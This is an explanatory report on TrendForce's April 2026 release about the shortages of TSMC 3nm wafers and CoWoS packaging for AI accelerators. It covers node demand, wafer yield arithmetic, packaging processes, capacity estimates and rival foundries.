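# TrendForce's April 2026 report on shortages of 3nm wafers and CoWoS packaging

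## What did TrendForce report in April 2026?

On 30 April 2026 TrendForce, a market research company in Taipei, published a press release about shortages in the production of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). TrendForce singled out shortages of 3nm wafers, the silicon discs on which chipmakers produce the most advanced processors in wide use, and of CoWoS packaging, which joins those processors to their memory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) supplies most of both. According to TrendForce, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had booked capacity and materials early, while Google and other large buyers had moved too late and could not get all the parts they needed. On 4 December the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported in *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (2026) that CoWoS capacity was still tight and that there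 was outside interest in whether Amazon's cloud business would add Samsung or Intel as a second source.

TrendForce sells memberships, data packages and consulting on the electronics industry. Kevin Lin founded it in 2000 as DRAMeXchange, a trading platform and research service for memory chips, and the company has since added displays, solar power, telecommunications and chip manufacturing. According to TrendForce's *About Us*, it employs more than 200 people, and over 60% of its clients are among the world's top 500 companies. It claims 500,000 subscribers on DRAMeXchange, which is now its memory-market site. The catalogue, TrendForce's *Semiconductor*, includes a server-market bulletin for US$11,000 a year and a Foundry Diamond membership, with figures on factory capacity, wafer prices and the number of wafers that major clients put into production. TrendForce's free releases help it find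 customers, and the 30 April release ends with the sales department's email address.

### The making of an AI accelerator

TrendForce wrote for people in the industry and explained few of its terms. These terms are easiest to learn by following the steps of making a chip.

An AI accelerator is a chip package for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). Buyers call it a chip, but it contains several pieces of silicon in one housing. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research group Epoch AI, names three critical inputs for leading accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 and B200: processor dies from the most advanced production lines, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and CoWoS packaging to put them together. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's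 CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

A company such as Nvidia or Google designs a chip's circuits and their layout on the silicon, then hands the layout to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. Each foundry has its own rules for what its machines can make. Engineers fit the layout to those rules early on, so moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work. According to TrendForce, most companies settle a design one to three years before the chip goes into production.

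The foundry then processes wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and deposit new material. They repeat this cycle for months to build up the chip's layers. TrendForce calls this stage "front-end". The industry sorts these processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as 5nm, 4nm and 3nm, which no longer correspond to any measured length. TSMC has made 3nm chips in volume since late 2022.

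The projector exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, about 858 square millimetres, in a single shot. Engineers call this the reticle size, and a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, cannot normally be larger. Once the foundry has tested the circuits on the finished wafer, it saws the wafer into dies and discards the bad ones. Because one die can hold only so much circuitry, accelerator designers put several side by side.

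Those dies need memory close by, because running an AI model requires moving huge quantities of numbers in and out of the processor, and ordinary circuit-board wiring is too coarse to carry them fast enough. Memory makers stack thin memory dies to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the packaging plant places the stacks right beside the processor. Both sit on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring that connects them. This side-by-side arrangement is called 2.5D packaging. In 3D packaging, one processor die sits directly on another.

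CoWoS is TSMC's version of 2.5D packaging, and its full name, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, describes the order of assembly. TSMC bonds the processor dies and the HBM to a wafer of interposers (chip on wafer), cuts that wafer into single units, and mounts each unit on a substrate, a board of layered wiring that connects the package to the server's circuit board. Because the interposers arrive on a wafer, the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month, as it does for chipmaking. TVBS News put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at roughly 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 130,000 by late 2026. These interposer wafers are separate from the 3nm wafers that the processor dies are cut from, and an accelerator needs part of each.

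Large packages tend to warp when they heat up. Substrate makers use T-glass, a glass cloth that expands very little, to keep them flat. After mounting, the packaging plant tests the complete unit and ships it to a company that builds servers. TSMC does much of this work itself, but specialist contractors called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) also package and test chips.

A chip can't be finished if any part is missing, so a company with plenty of 3nm dies but no substrates has nothing to sell. TrendForce's account of which companies won and lost in 2026 depends on this.

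### The claims in the release

TrendForce traces the shortages to 2023, when demand for AI began to surge. It says this created bottlenecks in 3nm to 2nm wafers and in 2.5D and 3D packaging. Cloud companies' customers faced the shortage too. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the firm's attempt to rent a small cluster of machines from "neoclouds", the smaller companies that rent out AI accelerators. The firm asked every neocloud it knew and found that other customers had already reserved everything.

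TrendForce mentions both 3nm and 2nm but explains only the 3nm shortage. Designers of AI chips are moving from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and the end of 2026. Makers of high-end phone and PC processors would normally have started leaving 3nm by then, but they have not yet moved to 2nm in large numbers, so both groups want the same production lines. TrendForce describes this crowding as short-term and adds that TSMC is hurrying to build more 3nm factories.

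TrendForce reported that CoWoS packaging has been in continuous shortage since 2023, even though TSMC has kept adding capacity. It said the shortage has also spread to packaging equipment makers, substrates and packaging materials.

TrendForce gives one physical reason why both shortages persist: AI chips are getting larger, so each one uses more wafer area and more packaging. An interposer three times the reticle size covers about 2,570 square millimetres and a 300-millimetre wafer about 70,700, so one wafer could yield at most 27 such interposers, even with no wasted area. Doubling the interposer's area would lower that maximum to 13, and TSMC could then process as many wafers as before but ship about half as many accelerators. TrendForce writes that consumption per chip is rising "exponentially", but gives no package sizes from which to calculate the rate.

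In the report's best-known passage, TrendForce writes that Nvidia was among the first to see capacity tightening and reserved large volumes of 4nm and 3nm wafers, CoWoS packaging, T-glass, substrates, printed circuit boards, HBM and solid-state drives ahead of time. Google and "other tech giants" also had strong demand, according to TrendForce, but delays in securing critical components left them short of materials and held back the growth of their products. TrendForce does not name these components, so Google may have lacked 3nm wafers or CoWoS, or something else such as substrates or glass cloth. It also does not name any other company that was late to secure supply.

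The headline's "arms race" also rests on this contrast. TrendForce uses the term to mean that AI companies now compete to reserve factory capacity and materials before their rivals do, as well as to design better chips. This is the boldest idea in the release, and the only evidence TrendForce gives for it there is the comparison of these two companies.

Customers who cannot get CoWoS from TSMC have looked elsewhere. TrendForce names two OSATs that have gained orders, the American company Amkor and SPIL, which belongs to the Taiwanese group ASE. It also names two rival technologies, Intel's EMIB and SPIL's FOEB. EMIB joins the dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of using a full interposer, and FOEB is a comparable bridge technology. Intel also appeals to some buyers because it manufactures in the United States.

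TrendForce expects the severe shortage of 2.5D packaging to "begin to ease slightly by 2027" because orders will keep spilling over to other suppliers and TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027. This forecast leaves room for a less severe shortage that lasts all through 2027. TrendForce also doesn't give a starting point for the 60%. Measured from the end of 2025, it would mean a much smaller addition than the same percentage measured from the end of 2026, after another year of building.

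TrendForce predicts that the world's 3nm wafer capacity will overtake that of 5nm and 4nm combined by the end of 2026. It expects 3nm to be the second-largest node by 2027, behind only 28nm. The 28nm node dates from the early 2010s, and several foundries use it to make the cheap, long-lived chips in cars, screens and household electronics. A process as expensive as 3nm rarely comes near 28nm's volume. Here, too, TrendForce gives a ranking without the wafer counts.

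### The report for paying customers

The release contains only one capacity figure, the 60%. TrendForce sells the rest of the numbers in a six-page report, *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026), dated 28 April, two days before the release. The report covers the same ground and uses the same phrase about an arms race. Its highlights and table of contents are free to read. The number 75,000 appears beside the download button, presumably as the price, with no currency given.

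The table of contents lists three sets of data that the free release lacks: the world's annual 2.5D packaging capacity from 2023 to 2027, the distribution of TSMC's 3nm clients from Q1 2025 to Q4 2026, and three major foundries' plans to expand 3nm and 2nm production between 2023 and 2030.

The client figures are the most relevant to the story of Nvidia and Google because they should show how TSMC's 3nm output is divided among its customers and whether Nvidia's share grew ahead of the others', though a report from April 2026 can only estimate the last three quarters of that year. The packaging figures would show how fast supply has grown, but measuring the shortage also requires a demand figure, and the contents page lists none.

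The highlights also give more detail than the release on what may follow CoWoS. TrendForce writes that larger chips are driving interest in CoWoP, CoPoS and 3D packaging. CoWoP leaves out the substrate and mounts the interposer directly onto the circuit board. CoPoS replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less area when the packages are large. TSMC's own 3D technology, SoIC, "prepares for takeoff" in one of the chapter titles. DIGITIMES's *CoWoS與SoIC共構台積電先進封裝護城河 藉深度整合強化系統級封裝優勢* (2026), a June research report, agrees on the timing. It expects CoWoS packages to keep growing and CoPoS to take over as the next generation. It describes SoIC as already in commercial use, with expanded capacity and rising volumes in 2027 and 2028. None of these developments could have helped buyers who were short of packaging in the spring of 2026.

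TrendForce's website also carries a third kind of publication, TrendForce News, which readers can easily mistake for the company's research. It is a news desk that says it works independently of the analysts. *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (TrendForce News, June 2026) took its percentages from institutional investors, as reported by the Taiwanese newspaper *Economic Daily News*. These percentages are not TrendForce findings and do not confirm or revise the April forecast.

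### Dominant supplier or only supplier?

Accounts of the release differ on how much of the 3nm supply TSMC controls. TrendForce's English text describes 3nm capacity as "currently dominated by TSMC" and refers to a "temporary single-supplier dynamic", while secondary reports of the Chinese-language release describe TSMC's supply as exclusive. The difference matters to buyers because they could turn to another supplier, perhaps for a worse product, if TSMC were only dominant, but would have to wait if it were the sole supplier.

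The English wording supports the weaker reading. TrendForce writes that Samsung and Intel "remain behind TSMC in 3 nm foundry progress", which implies that both are working at 3nm but doing less well. "Dominated" would also be an odd word for a market with one seller. The paid report supports the same reading. In its highlights, TSMC dominates while Samsung and Intel lag, and its table of expansion plans covers three foundries, almost certainly these three. The trade site SemiMedia also read the release this way. Its 7 May summary, *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026), calls TSMC the "main supplier" of 3nm chips.

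TrendForce derives the term "single-supplier" from the lead time of chip design, so it is more than a translation error. If a company chose TSMC's 3nm process in 2024 for an accelerator due in 2026, and TSMC then ran out of wafers, the company could not send the same layout to Samsung. It would have to adapt the design to Samsung's rules, order new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and test the result, which would delay the product by a year or more. TSMC is therefore this company's only supplier, regardless of what Samsung's factories can do. The word "temporary" also fits, because the company can choose again for its next design. "Exclusive supply" fairly describes what many buyers with a finished 3nm design faced in 2026, but not the 3nm market as a whole.

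## Why did 3nm wafers run short?

TSMC's hold on customers with finished 3nm designs mattered mainly because it had no 3nm wafers to spare in 2026. AI chipmakers had started using 3nm production lines that phone and PC chips still occupied, and TSMC had not planned to build more of those lines.

### Phone chips and AI chips on the same node

Until 2025, AI chips and phone processors mostly used different nodes. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AMD's Instinct MI300 series came from TSMC's 5nm generation, which includes its slightly improved 4nm processes, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. The 3nm lines served companies such as Apple and MediaTek, whose main chips are phone processors. Apple was the dominant customer. SemiAnalysis' *Apple TSMC The Partnership That Built* projects that Apple will take 67% of A14, a TSMC node due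 in 2028, and calls that its highest share since 3nm, which implies that Apple once took at least two thirds of 3nm output.

The next AI accelerators were designed for 3nm. Amazon describes Trainium3 as its first 3nm AI chip, and analysts generally say that Nvidia's Rubin (the successor to Blackwell) and Google's newest TPUs use the same node. Phone chips were still using 3nm capacity, because TSMC only began high-volume production at 2nm in the fourth quarter of 2025, and a new node takes time to reach full output.

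TSMC lists more uses for 3nm than TrendForce does. In April 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, named smartphones, AI, automotive, connected devices and HBM base dies in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The base die is the bottom layer of a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It controls the memory dies above it and passes their data to the processor. An accelerator whose memory has a 3nm base die therefore uses TSMC's 3nm output for both its processor and its memory.

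Ordinary server processors (CPUs) add to the demand for wafers. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need CPUs to run programs and coordinate the work of the accelerators. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei described a resurgence of CPUs in AI data centres. He said that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers between CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, since all of them use the same leading-edge processes. TSMC leaves CPUs out of its AI revenue figures because it cannot tell which ones end up in AI servers, so those figures understate how much of its output goes to AI.

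TSMC's accounts, which divide wafer revenue by node, show the change. The first two rows below come from the April and July calls. The third comes from the October call, which 张 (2026) transcribed in *台积电法说会* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue (US$ billion) | 2nm | 3nm | 5nm and 4nm | 7nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35.9 | not listed | 25% | 36% | 13% |
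| Second | 40.2 | 3% | 30% | 33% | 11% |
| Third | 46.7 | 8% | 33% | 28% | 10% |

The 3nm share rose slowly before 2026, from 20% in the third quarter of 2024 (TSMC, 2024) to 23% a year later (TSMC, 2025). It then gained ten points in the next four quarters, while total revenue grew by 41%. Multiplying the shares by total revenue gives roughly $7.6 billion from 3nm in the third quarter of 2025 and $15.4 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Both figures are somewhat too high, because total revenue also includes packaging and other services. Higher prices account for part of the doubling, so the number of wafers grew by less.

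The same calculation for 5nm and 4nm gives about $13 billion in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Sales of this older generation held steady while 3nm sales climbed. So although TrendForce describes AI chips as "transitioning" from 4nm to 3nm, most of the new demand seems to have added to the old demand rather than replacing it. TSMC can convert 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers, but doing so takes capacity from customers who still want 5nm.

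Phone makers also gave up some 3nm capacity without moving to 2nm. Memory prices had risen steeply, which made phones and PCs more expensive and reduced sales of cheaper models. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 11% in the first quarter and another 4% in the second, though Wei said that high-end phones, which are most likely to contain 3nm chips, were doing better. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, SemiAnalysis calls the smartphone industry the "release valve" because TSMC can give capacity to AI chips when phone makers order fewer wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated in its March 2026 report that AI would take just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

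If that is roughly right, TrendForce's account of the overlap explains how the shortage began better than how long it will last. Phone and PC chips would have nearly gone from 3nm by 2027, so the overlap would have nearly ended, but SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years. When an analyst asked Wei in April what was driving demand for 3nm, he named only AI and high-performance computing.

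### How many accelerators one wafer yields

An accelerator uses far more of a wafer than a phone chip does. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

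For a die of 800 square millimetres, just under the reticle size, on a 300-millimetre wafer, the first term is 88.4 and the second is 23.6, which leaves 64 whole dies. That would be enough for 32 accelerators with two dies each, the arrangement Nvidia chose for Blackwell.

Some of those dies will be faulty. TSMC does not publish its 3nm yield, the share of dies that work, so it has to be estimated from an assumed defect rate. If defects fall at random, at an average of 0.05 per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−0.05A), with A in square centimetres. For the 8-square-centimetre accelerator die that is 67%, so the wafer gives 42 good dies, or 21 accelerators. The real number could be higher, since designers often include spare circuits and sell dies with a few faulty circuits switched off.

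For a phone processor of 100 square millimetres, the formula gives 640 dies per wafer. At the same defect rate, 95% of them work, so the wafer yields about 608 good chips. The phone die is an eighth the size of the larger die, but a wafer holds ten times as many because small dies waste less space at the wafer's edge. A smaller die is also less likely to contain a defect.

| Assumed product | Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.05 defects per cm² | Finished products per wafer |
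|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, one die | 100 mm² | 640 | 95% | 608 |
| AI accelerator, two dies | 800 mm² each | 64 | 67% | 21 |

On these assumptions, a phone maker that cancels 10,000 wafers gives up 6 million processors and frees enough capacity for 210,000 accelerators. A million accelerators would need about 47,600 wafers. Cancelled phone orders can therefore ease the shortage of AI chips, but phone sales would have to fall very far to make a moderate difference.

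### Why TSMC had not built more 3nm lines

TSMC normally stops expanding a node once it reaches a planned size. Wei explained this in April, just before announcing that the company would make an exception for 3nm.

The rule makes financial sense because a foundry spreads the cost of its machines over several years and earns the most from a node once that cost has been written off. More than three years into 3nm production, TSMC did not expect the node's gross margin to reach the company average until the second half of 2026. Haas Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, noted that some of the 3nm equipment would be fully written off by 2027. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, replied that margins on earlier nodes had generally been very high after that point. A new 3nm factory would restart the write-off with full-price machines, and the node's best customers might be about to leave it. TSMC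 also reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node, which was 2nm in 2026, to keep production close to the research teams.

AI demand upset this calculation, but TSMC could only add capacity slowly. Wei said a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. TrendForce dates the surge in AI demand to 2023. If TSMC had started a 3nm factory at the start of that year, it would have been built by 2025 or 2026 and reached full output between 2026 and 2028. To have plenty of wafers in the spring of 2026, TSMC would have had to commit the money around the time ChatGPT appeared, or earlier. It announced three new 3nm factories in April 2026 and a fourth in October. None will produce in volume before 2027.

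TSMC's past growth also shows how unusual the demand was. Its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reported from the October call. Advanced nodes have grown faster than that average, which includes old nodes, but TSMC still had to supply a 3nm node whose revenue doubled in a year.

In the meantime, TSMC is trying to get more 3nm wafers from its existing factories. It is converting 5nm equipment in Tainan to 3nm, raising the output of each machine, and sharing work among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Sharing is possible because a chip has dozens of layers and only some of them need the most advanced machines. Another factory can process the coarser layers, which frees time on the 3nm line for more wafers. With part of the work done elsewhere, the 3nm lines can finish more wafers than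 their rated capacity, so SemiAnalysis expects their "effective" utilization to pass 100% in the second half of 2026.

TSMC is closing two old factories for smaller wafers and using the space to support leading-edge production. It also raised its 2026 budget for buildings and equipment from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, after spending $101 billion over the previous three years combined. Wei said in July that part of the increase pays for higher equipment prices rather than more equipment. Money was probably not the tightest limit. In April, Wei described trying to bring forward equipment deliveries and the construction of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. In July, Huang foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion plans, but by October, according to 박, the company described equipment supply as still tight.

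### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Customers who couldn't get wafers from TSMC had little chance of getting them elsewhere in time. TrendForce says this is because companies settle their designs one to three years ahead. Wei gave a longer estimate in July, saying that it takes about five years for a customer to learn a foundry's new technology, try it out on test chips, and then prepare capacity and increase production with the foundry.

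TrendForce counts the time from a settled design to production, while Wei counts from the first choice of a technology to high-volume production. Wei also has an obvious interest in making a change of foundry sound hard. But even by TrendForce's lower figure, customers can't change foundries quickly.

The alternatives to TSMC were also weaker. Samsung began making 3nm chips in June 2022, some months before TSMC, so it lags more in yields and customers than in timing. In 2025, Intel started volume production of 18A, which it considers a 2nm-class process, mainly for its own processors. Neither company had TSMC's record of making large chips for outside customers at these nodes. Wei called Intel a "formidable" competitor in April and noted that Intel and Tesla are also TSMC's customers.

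Samsung has nonetheless won some AI work. Tesla signed deals with it, and it makes the LPU, a chip for running AI models that Nvidia gained with a business it acquired. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Wei in April that the LPU looked like Samsung's first real inroad into AI. It may be, but the chip was already with Samsung before Nvidia owned it, so it is weak evidence that customers can leave TSMC. If anything, it is an example of lock-in at Samsung, because the current LPU stayed there even though Nvidia is one of TSMC's largest customers. Wei spoke only of working with the customer on the next generation.

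*The GPU Tsunami*, by Creative Strategies, makes a better argument for Samsung and Intel. They don't need to match TSMC, and only have to become usable where TSMC is short of capacity, too expensive, or a risk because one company handles so much production. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan similarly suggested to Wei in April that customers were going elsewhere mostly because TSMC was full. Wei didn't dispute this, and repeated that new factories take two to three years. If Hariharan is right, rivals could win designs now for products due around 2028 without having the better process, but that would not have helped anyone in 2026.

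Elon Musk's answer to the shortage is Terafab, a plan to build his own chip factory. In April Wei dismissed the idea that a newcomer could hurry, saying there were "no shortcuts". By October TSMC was in talks with the project about using its capacity, 张 reported. The talks were still preliminary. Wei said several forms of cooperation were possible if TSMC ran the factory. Terafab might then add to the world's supply of advanced wafers, but it would not give customers a second supplier.

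### Capacity, prices and the size of the gap

TSMC publishes revenue by node but not the number of 3nm wafers it makes, so the capacity figures come from outsiders. In March, *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the market research company IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its 3nm target to 165,000 wafers a month. In June, *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site TechNode, gave a range of 160,000 to 175,000 for the second quarter. The figures are close, but TechNode relied on unnamed supply-chain sources, and IDC reported a target rather than actual output.

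At a production rate of 165,000 3nm wafers a month, AI would use almost 100,000, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate that it takes just under 60%. Some of those wafers are presumably for CPUs, networking chips and base dies rather than accelerators. The million accelerators in the worked example would use 29% of a month's 3nm production.

Prices have risen much less than one might expect in such a severe shortage. Zeng reported that wafer prices had risen by more than 5%, and TechNode's sources expected a further increase of up to 15% for 3nm in the second half of 2026. In July Wei said that he was jealous of the memory makers' profit margins, but that customers could not survive if TSMC suddenly charged four or five times as much. He presents this restraint as loyalty to partners, but it presumably also helps TSMC keep those customers for the next node.

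A 15% price increase would do little to reduce demand from AI companies. TSMC's second-quarter 3nm revenue, roughly estimated above at $12 billion, works out at around $24,000 per wafer if the lines made 165,000 wafers a month, though this figure is again on the high side. With 21 accelerators to a wafer, the 3nm silicon in each one costs about $1,160, and a 15% increase adds $174 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The phone processor in the example costs about $40 and would go up by $6. Even that increase matters to phone makers, because they work with thin margins and were already paying much more for memory. Higher wafer prices therefore reduce demand for phone chips before they reduce demand for accelerators.

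Demand exceeds supply at these prices, so TSMC has to decide who gets the wafers. Wei said in April that the company does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among customers. But TSMC needs some rule for allocating wafers it doesn't sell to the highest bidder, and an obvious one is to put early orders with firm commitments first. When money alone can't buy a wafer at short notice, a company gains by booking before its rivals, which is a sounder basis for TrendForce's "arms race" than the release itself gives.

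The size of the gap is unclear. Creative Strategies offers a "ballpark estimate" that demand for leading-edge wafers is 110–120% of capacity. On the July call, Deutsche Bank analyst Robert Sanders said investors assumed that demand for 3nm and below was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was even larger. Wei called the gap "very big" but gave no number. The two estimates cover somewhat different nodes, and neither comes with a published calculation.

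Orders are a poor guide to true demand, because customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, and several of them may be planning to win the same business. Wei said in July that every customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own forecast and checks on the progress of data centres, so that its chips will not end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to the United States to look at construction and power supply. According to 박, it concluded that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for limits on electricity and on its customers' finances, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. That conclusion benefits TSMC by supporting its prices and its share price, but the company is also spending more than $60 billion in 2026 on the assumption that it is true.

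## Why has CoWoS packaging been short since 2023?

When the CoWoS shortage began in 2023, TSMC had spare capacity for processor wafers because phones, PCs and ordinary servers were selling badly. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reports that the 5nm lines, which also made Nvidia's H100 accelerator, were running at less than 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered H100 dies long before it could use them, and TSMC kept the nearly finished wafers in a "die bank" until the packaging lines had room. Customers were waiting months for H100s while the dies sat in storage, so chipmaking was not the cause of the delay.

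CoWoS had no idle production lines. Most of its output already went into AI chips, so weak phone sales didn't free any capacity, and demand for AI chips had used up the remaining spare capacity by the end of March 2023.

### From blank wafer to finished package

SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes how TSMC makes interposers from a blank silicon wafer for CoWoS-S, the original version of the process. TSMC etches deep, narrow holes into the wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and signals between the chips above and the substrate below. TSMC then builds several layers of copper wiring on top of the wafer and adds tiny copper pillars tipped with solder, where the dies will sit.

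The interposer has no transistors, so TSMC does not need its newest machines to make it. But it is larger than one reticle, so TSMC prints it in several exposures and joins the patterns at their edges, which is called reticle stitching. If two exposures are misaligned, the wires that cross the seam do not meet.

In the next step, chip-on-wafer, a machine called a flip-chip bonder turns each processor die and HBM stack face down and places it on the solder tips. The whole wafer passes through an oven, which melts the solder. TSMC fills the gaps under the dies with resin, encases the dies in more resin and polishes the top flat. Then it turns the wafer over and grinds the underside until the ends of the copper vias show and the interposer is about 100 microns thick, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper.

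This step can fail in many ways. An H100 has one 814-square-millimetre processor die and six memory positions, one of which holds blank silicon in the common version. The five working stacks have 1,024 data lines each, so memory alone needs more than 5,000 good connections. A die may be placed slightly out of position, a solder joint may fail to form, or the thinned silicon may crack or peel apart.

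In the last stage, called on-substrate, TSMC adds larger solder bumps to the underside of the wafer, cuts it into separate units and solders each unit to its substrate. Silicon expands less than the substrate when heated, so the unit can bend as it cools and pull some of its joints apart. Final testing finds the units that do not work.

A packaging failure costs more the later it happens. A bad interposer wastes some silicon and copper, but TSMC usually cannot recover the dies once they are attached. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore counts the processor dies and memory in a failed package as lost. It estimates that an Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100, costs $3,480 to manufacture, and that the price of processing one CoWoS-S wafer is $12,000. At about 20 packages per wafer, packaging costs $600 per accelerator, so a packaging fault destroys parts worth several times the packaging.

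TrendForce says that packaging equipment is also short, but its release does not name the machines. In July 2023, when TSMC was placing rush orders for a new packaging factory in Zhunan, SemiAnalysis counted 28 suppliers behind CoWoS and HBM and expected most of them to gain little. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC had spare capacity in another packaging technology, used mainly for phone processors, which shares some of the deposition, plating, grinding, moulding and die-placement steps with CoWoS, so it could reassign some of those machines. They do not list deep-via etching among the shared steps, so the etchers were presumably harder to reassign.

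TSMC's Zhunan factory opened in June 2023 with room for perhaps a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, across all of the company's advanced packaging technologies. That was several times TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the time, but the company had yet to fill most of the space with machines.

### Silicon, polymer and bridges

TSMC makes three versions of CoWoS, which differ in the interposer.

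CoWoS-S uses the single sheet of silicon described above. Silicon allows very fine wiring, but a sheet 100 microns thick becomes more fragile as it gets wider. On its product page, TSMC gives a maximum of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, and recommends the other two versions for anything larger.

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. This is cheaper, and the softer material absorbs some of the strain when the dies and the substrate expand by different amounts. But its wires and the gaps between them are at least 2 microns wide, so fewer wires fit between two dies. Patel and colleagues believed that AMD had designed its MI300 accelerator for CoWoS-R, then switched to CoWoS-S because it feared warping. TSMC seems to have more confidence in CoWoS-R now. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*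 (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that TSMC chose CoWoS-R for a cooling experiment on a 3.3-reticle package because it tolerates warping better.

CoWoS-L combines the two materials. TSMC makes small silicon bridges with wires less than a micron wide and places them only where two dies need a dense connection. It sets the bridges in a moulded interposer, with coarser wiring above and below for power and the remaining signals. The interposer can be made well over 3.3 reticles in size because it has no large silicon sheet to crack.

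Nvidia needed that room for Blackwell, which has two processor dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks. If each stack covers 121 square millimetres, as Epoch AI assumes, the dies and stacks together cover about 2,570 square millimetres. That would nearly fill the largest CoWoS-S interposer, even without gaps between the parts. TSMC has made CoWoS-L at 3.5 reticles in volume since 2024, and according to Epoch AI, Blackwell was the first product to use it.

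The lines TSMC had rushed to install for Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, made silicon interposers. Blackwell needed different equipment to place silicon bridges, mould the interposer around them and wire both of its faces. CoWoS-S capacity therefore could not be counted one for one as CoWoS-L capacity, although most published estimates add the two together.

The new version, CoWoS-L, also started with lower yields. Epoch AI writes that a mask change had solved the problem by late 2024, but it still assumes a lower yield for L than for CoWoS-S in 2025, because L is newer and more complex. It also prices an L wafer at $17,000, compared with $12,000 for S.

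### Eight times the capacity in three years

CoWoS was a niche product for its first decade. TSMC began volume production in 2012 with a programmable chip for Xilinx, and by August 2019 it counted a little over 60 designs in production or development. ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In mid-2023, according to Patel and colleagues, Wei said a customer had called within the previous two days to ask for a big increase in packaging, "especially in the CoWoS". TSMC had not yet decided how to respond.

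TSMC has been adding capacity ever since, but it does not publish how much. Epoch AI has assembled year-end figures from trade publications. A TrendForce news story, *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (December 2025), cites higher figures from the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*. In March, Zeng reported IDC's target for the end of 2026, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) summarises an estimate for the same date from the Taiwanese site TechNews.

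| End of year | Estimated TSMC CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | TrendForce (news desk) |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 120,000–130,000 | TrendForce (news desk) |
| 2026 | 125,000 | Zeng |
| 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

All of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates made before the end of the year. Zeng's 125,000 is more than eight times 14,500, the middle of the 2023 range. That roughly matches TSMC's own account. Jun He, its vice president for advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that the company had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years, according to another TrendForce news story, *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Three full doublings from 14,500 would give 116,000.

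Even with that growth, customers wanted more. The investment bank UBS estimated that Nvidia alone would need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. Epoch AI's year-end figures imply that TSMC could process fewer than that, about 650,000, for all its customers in 2025.

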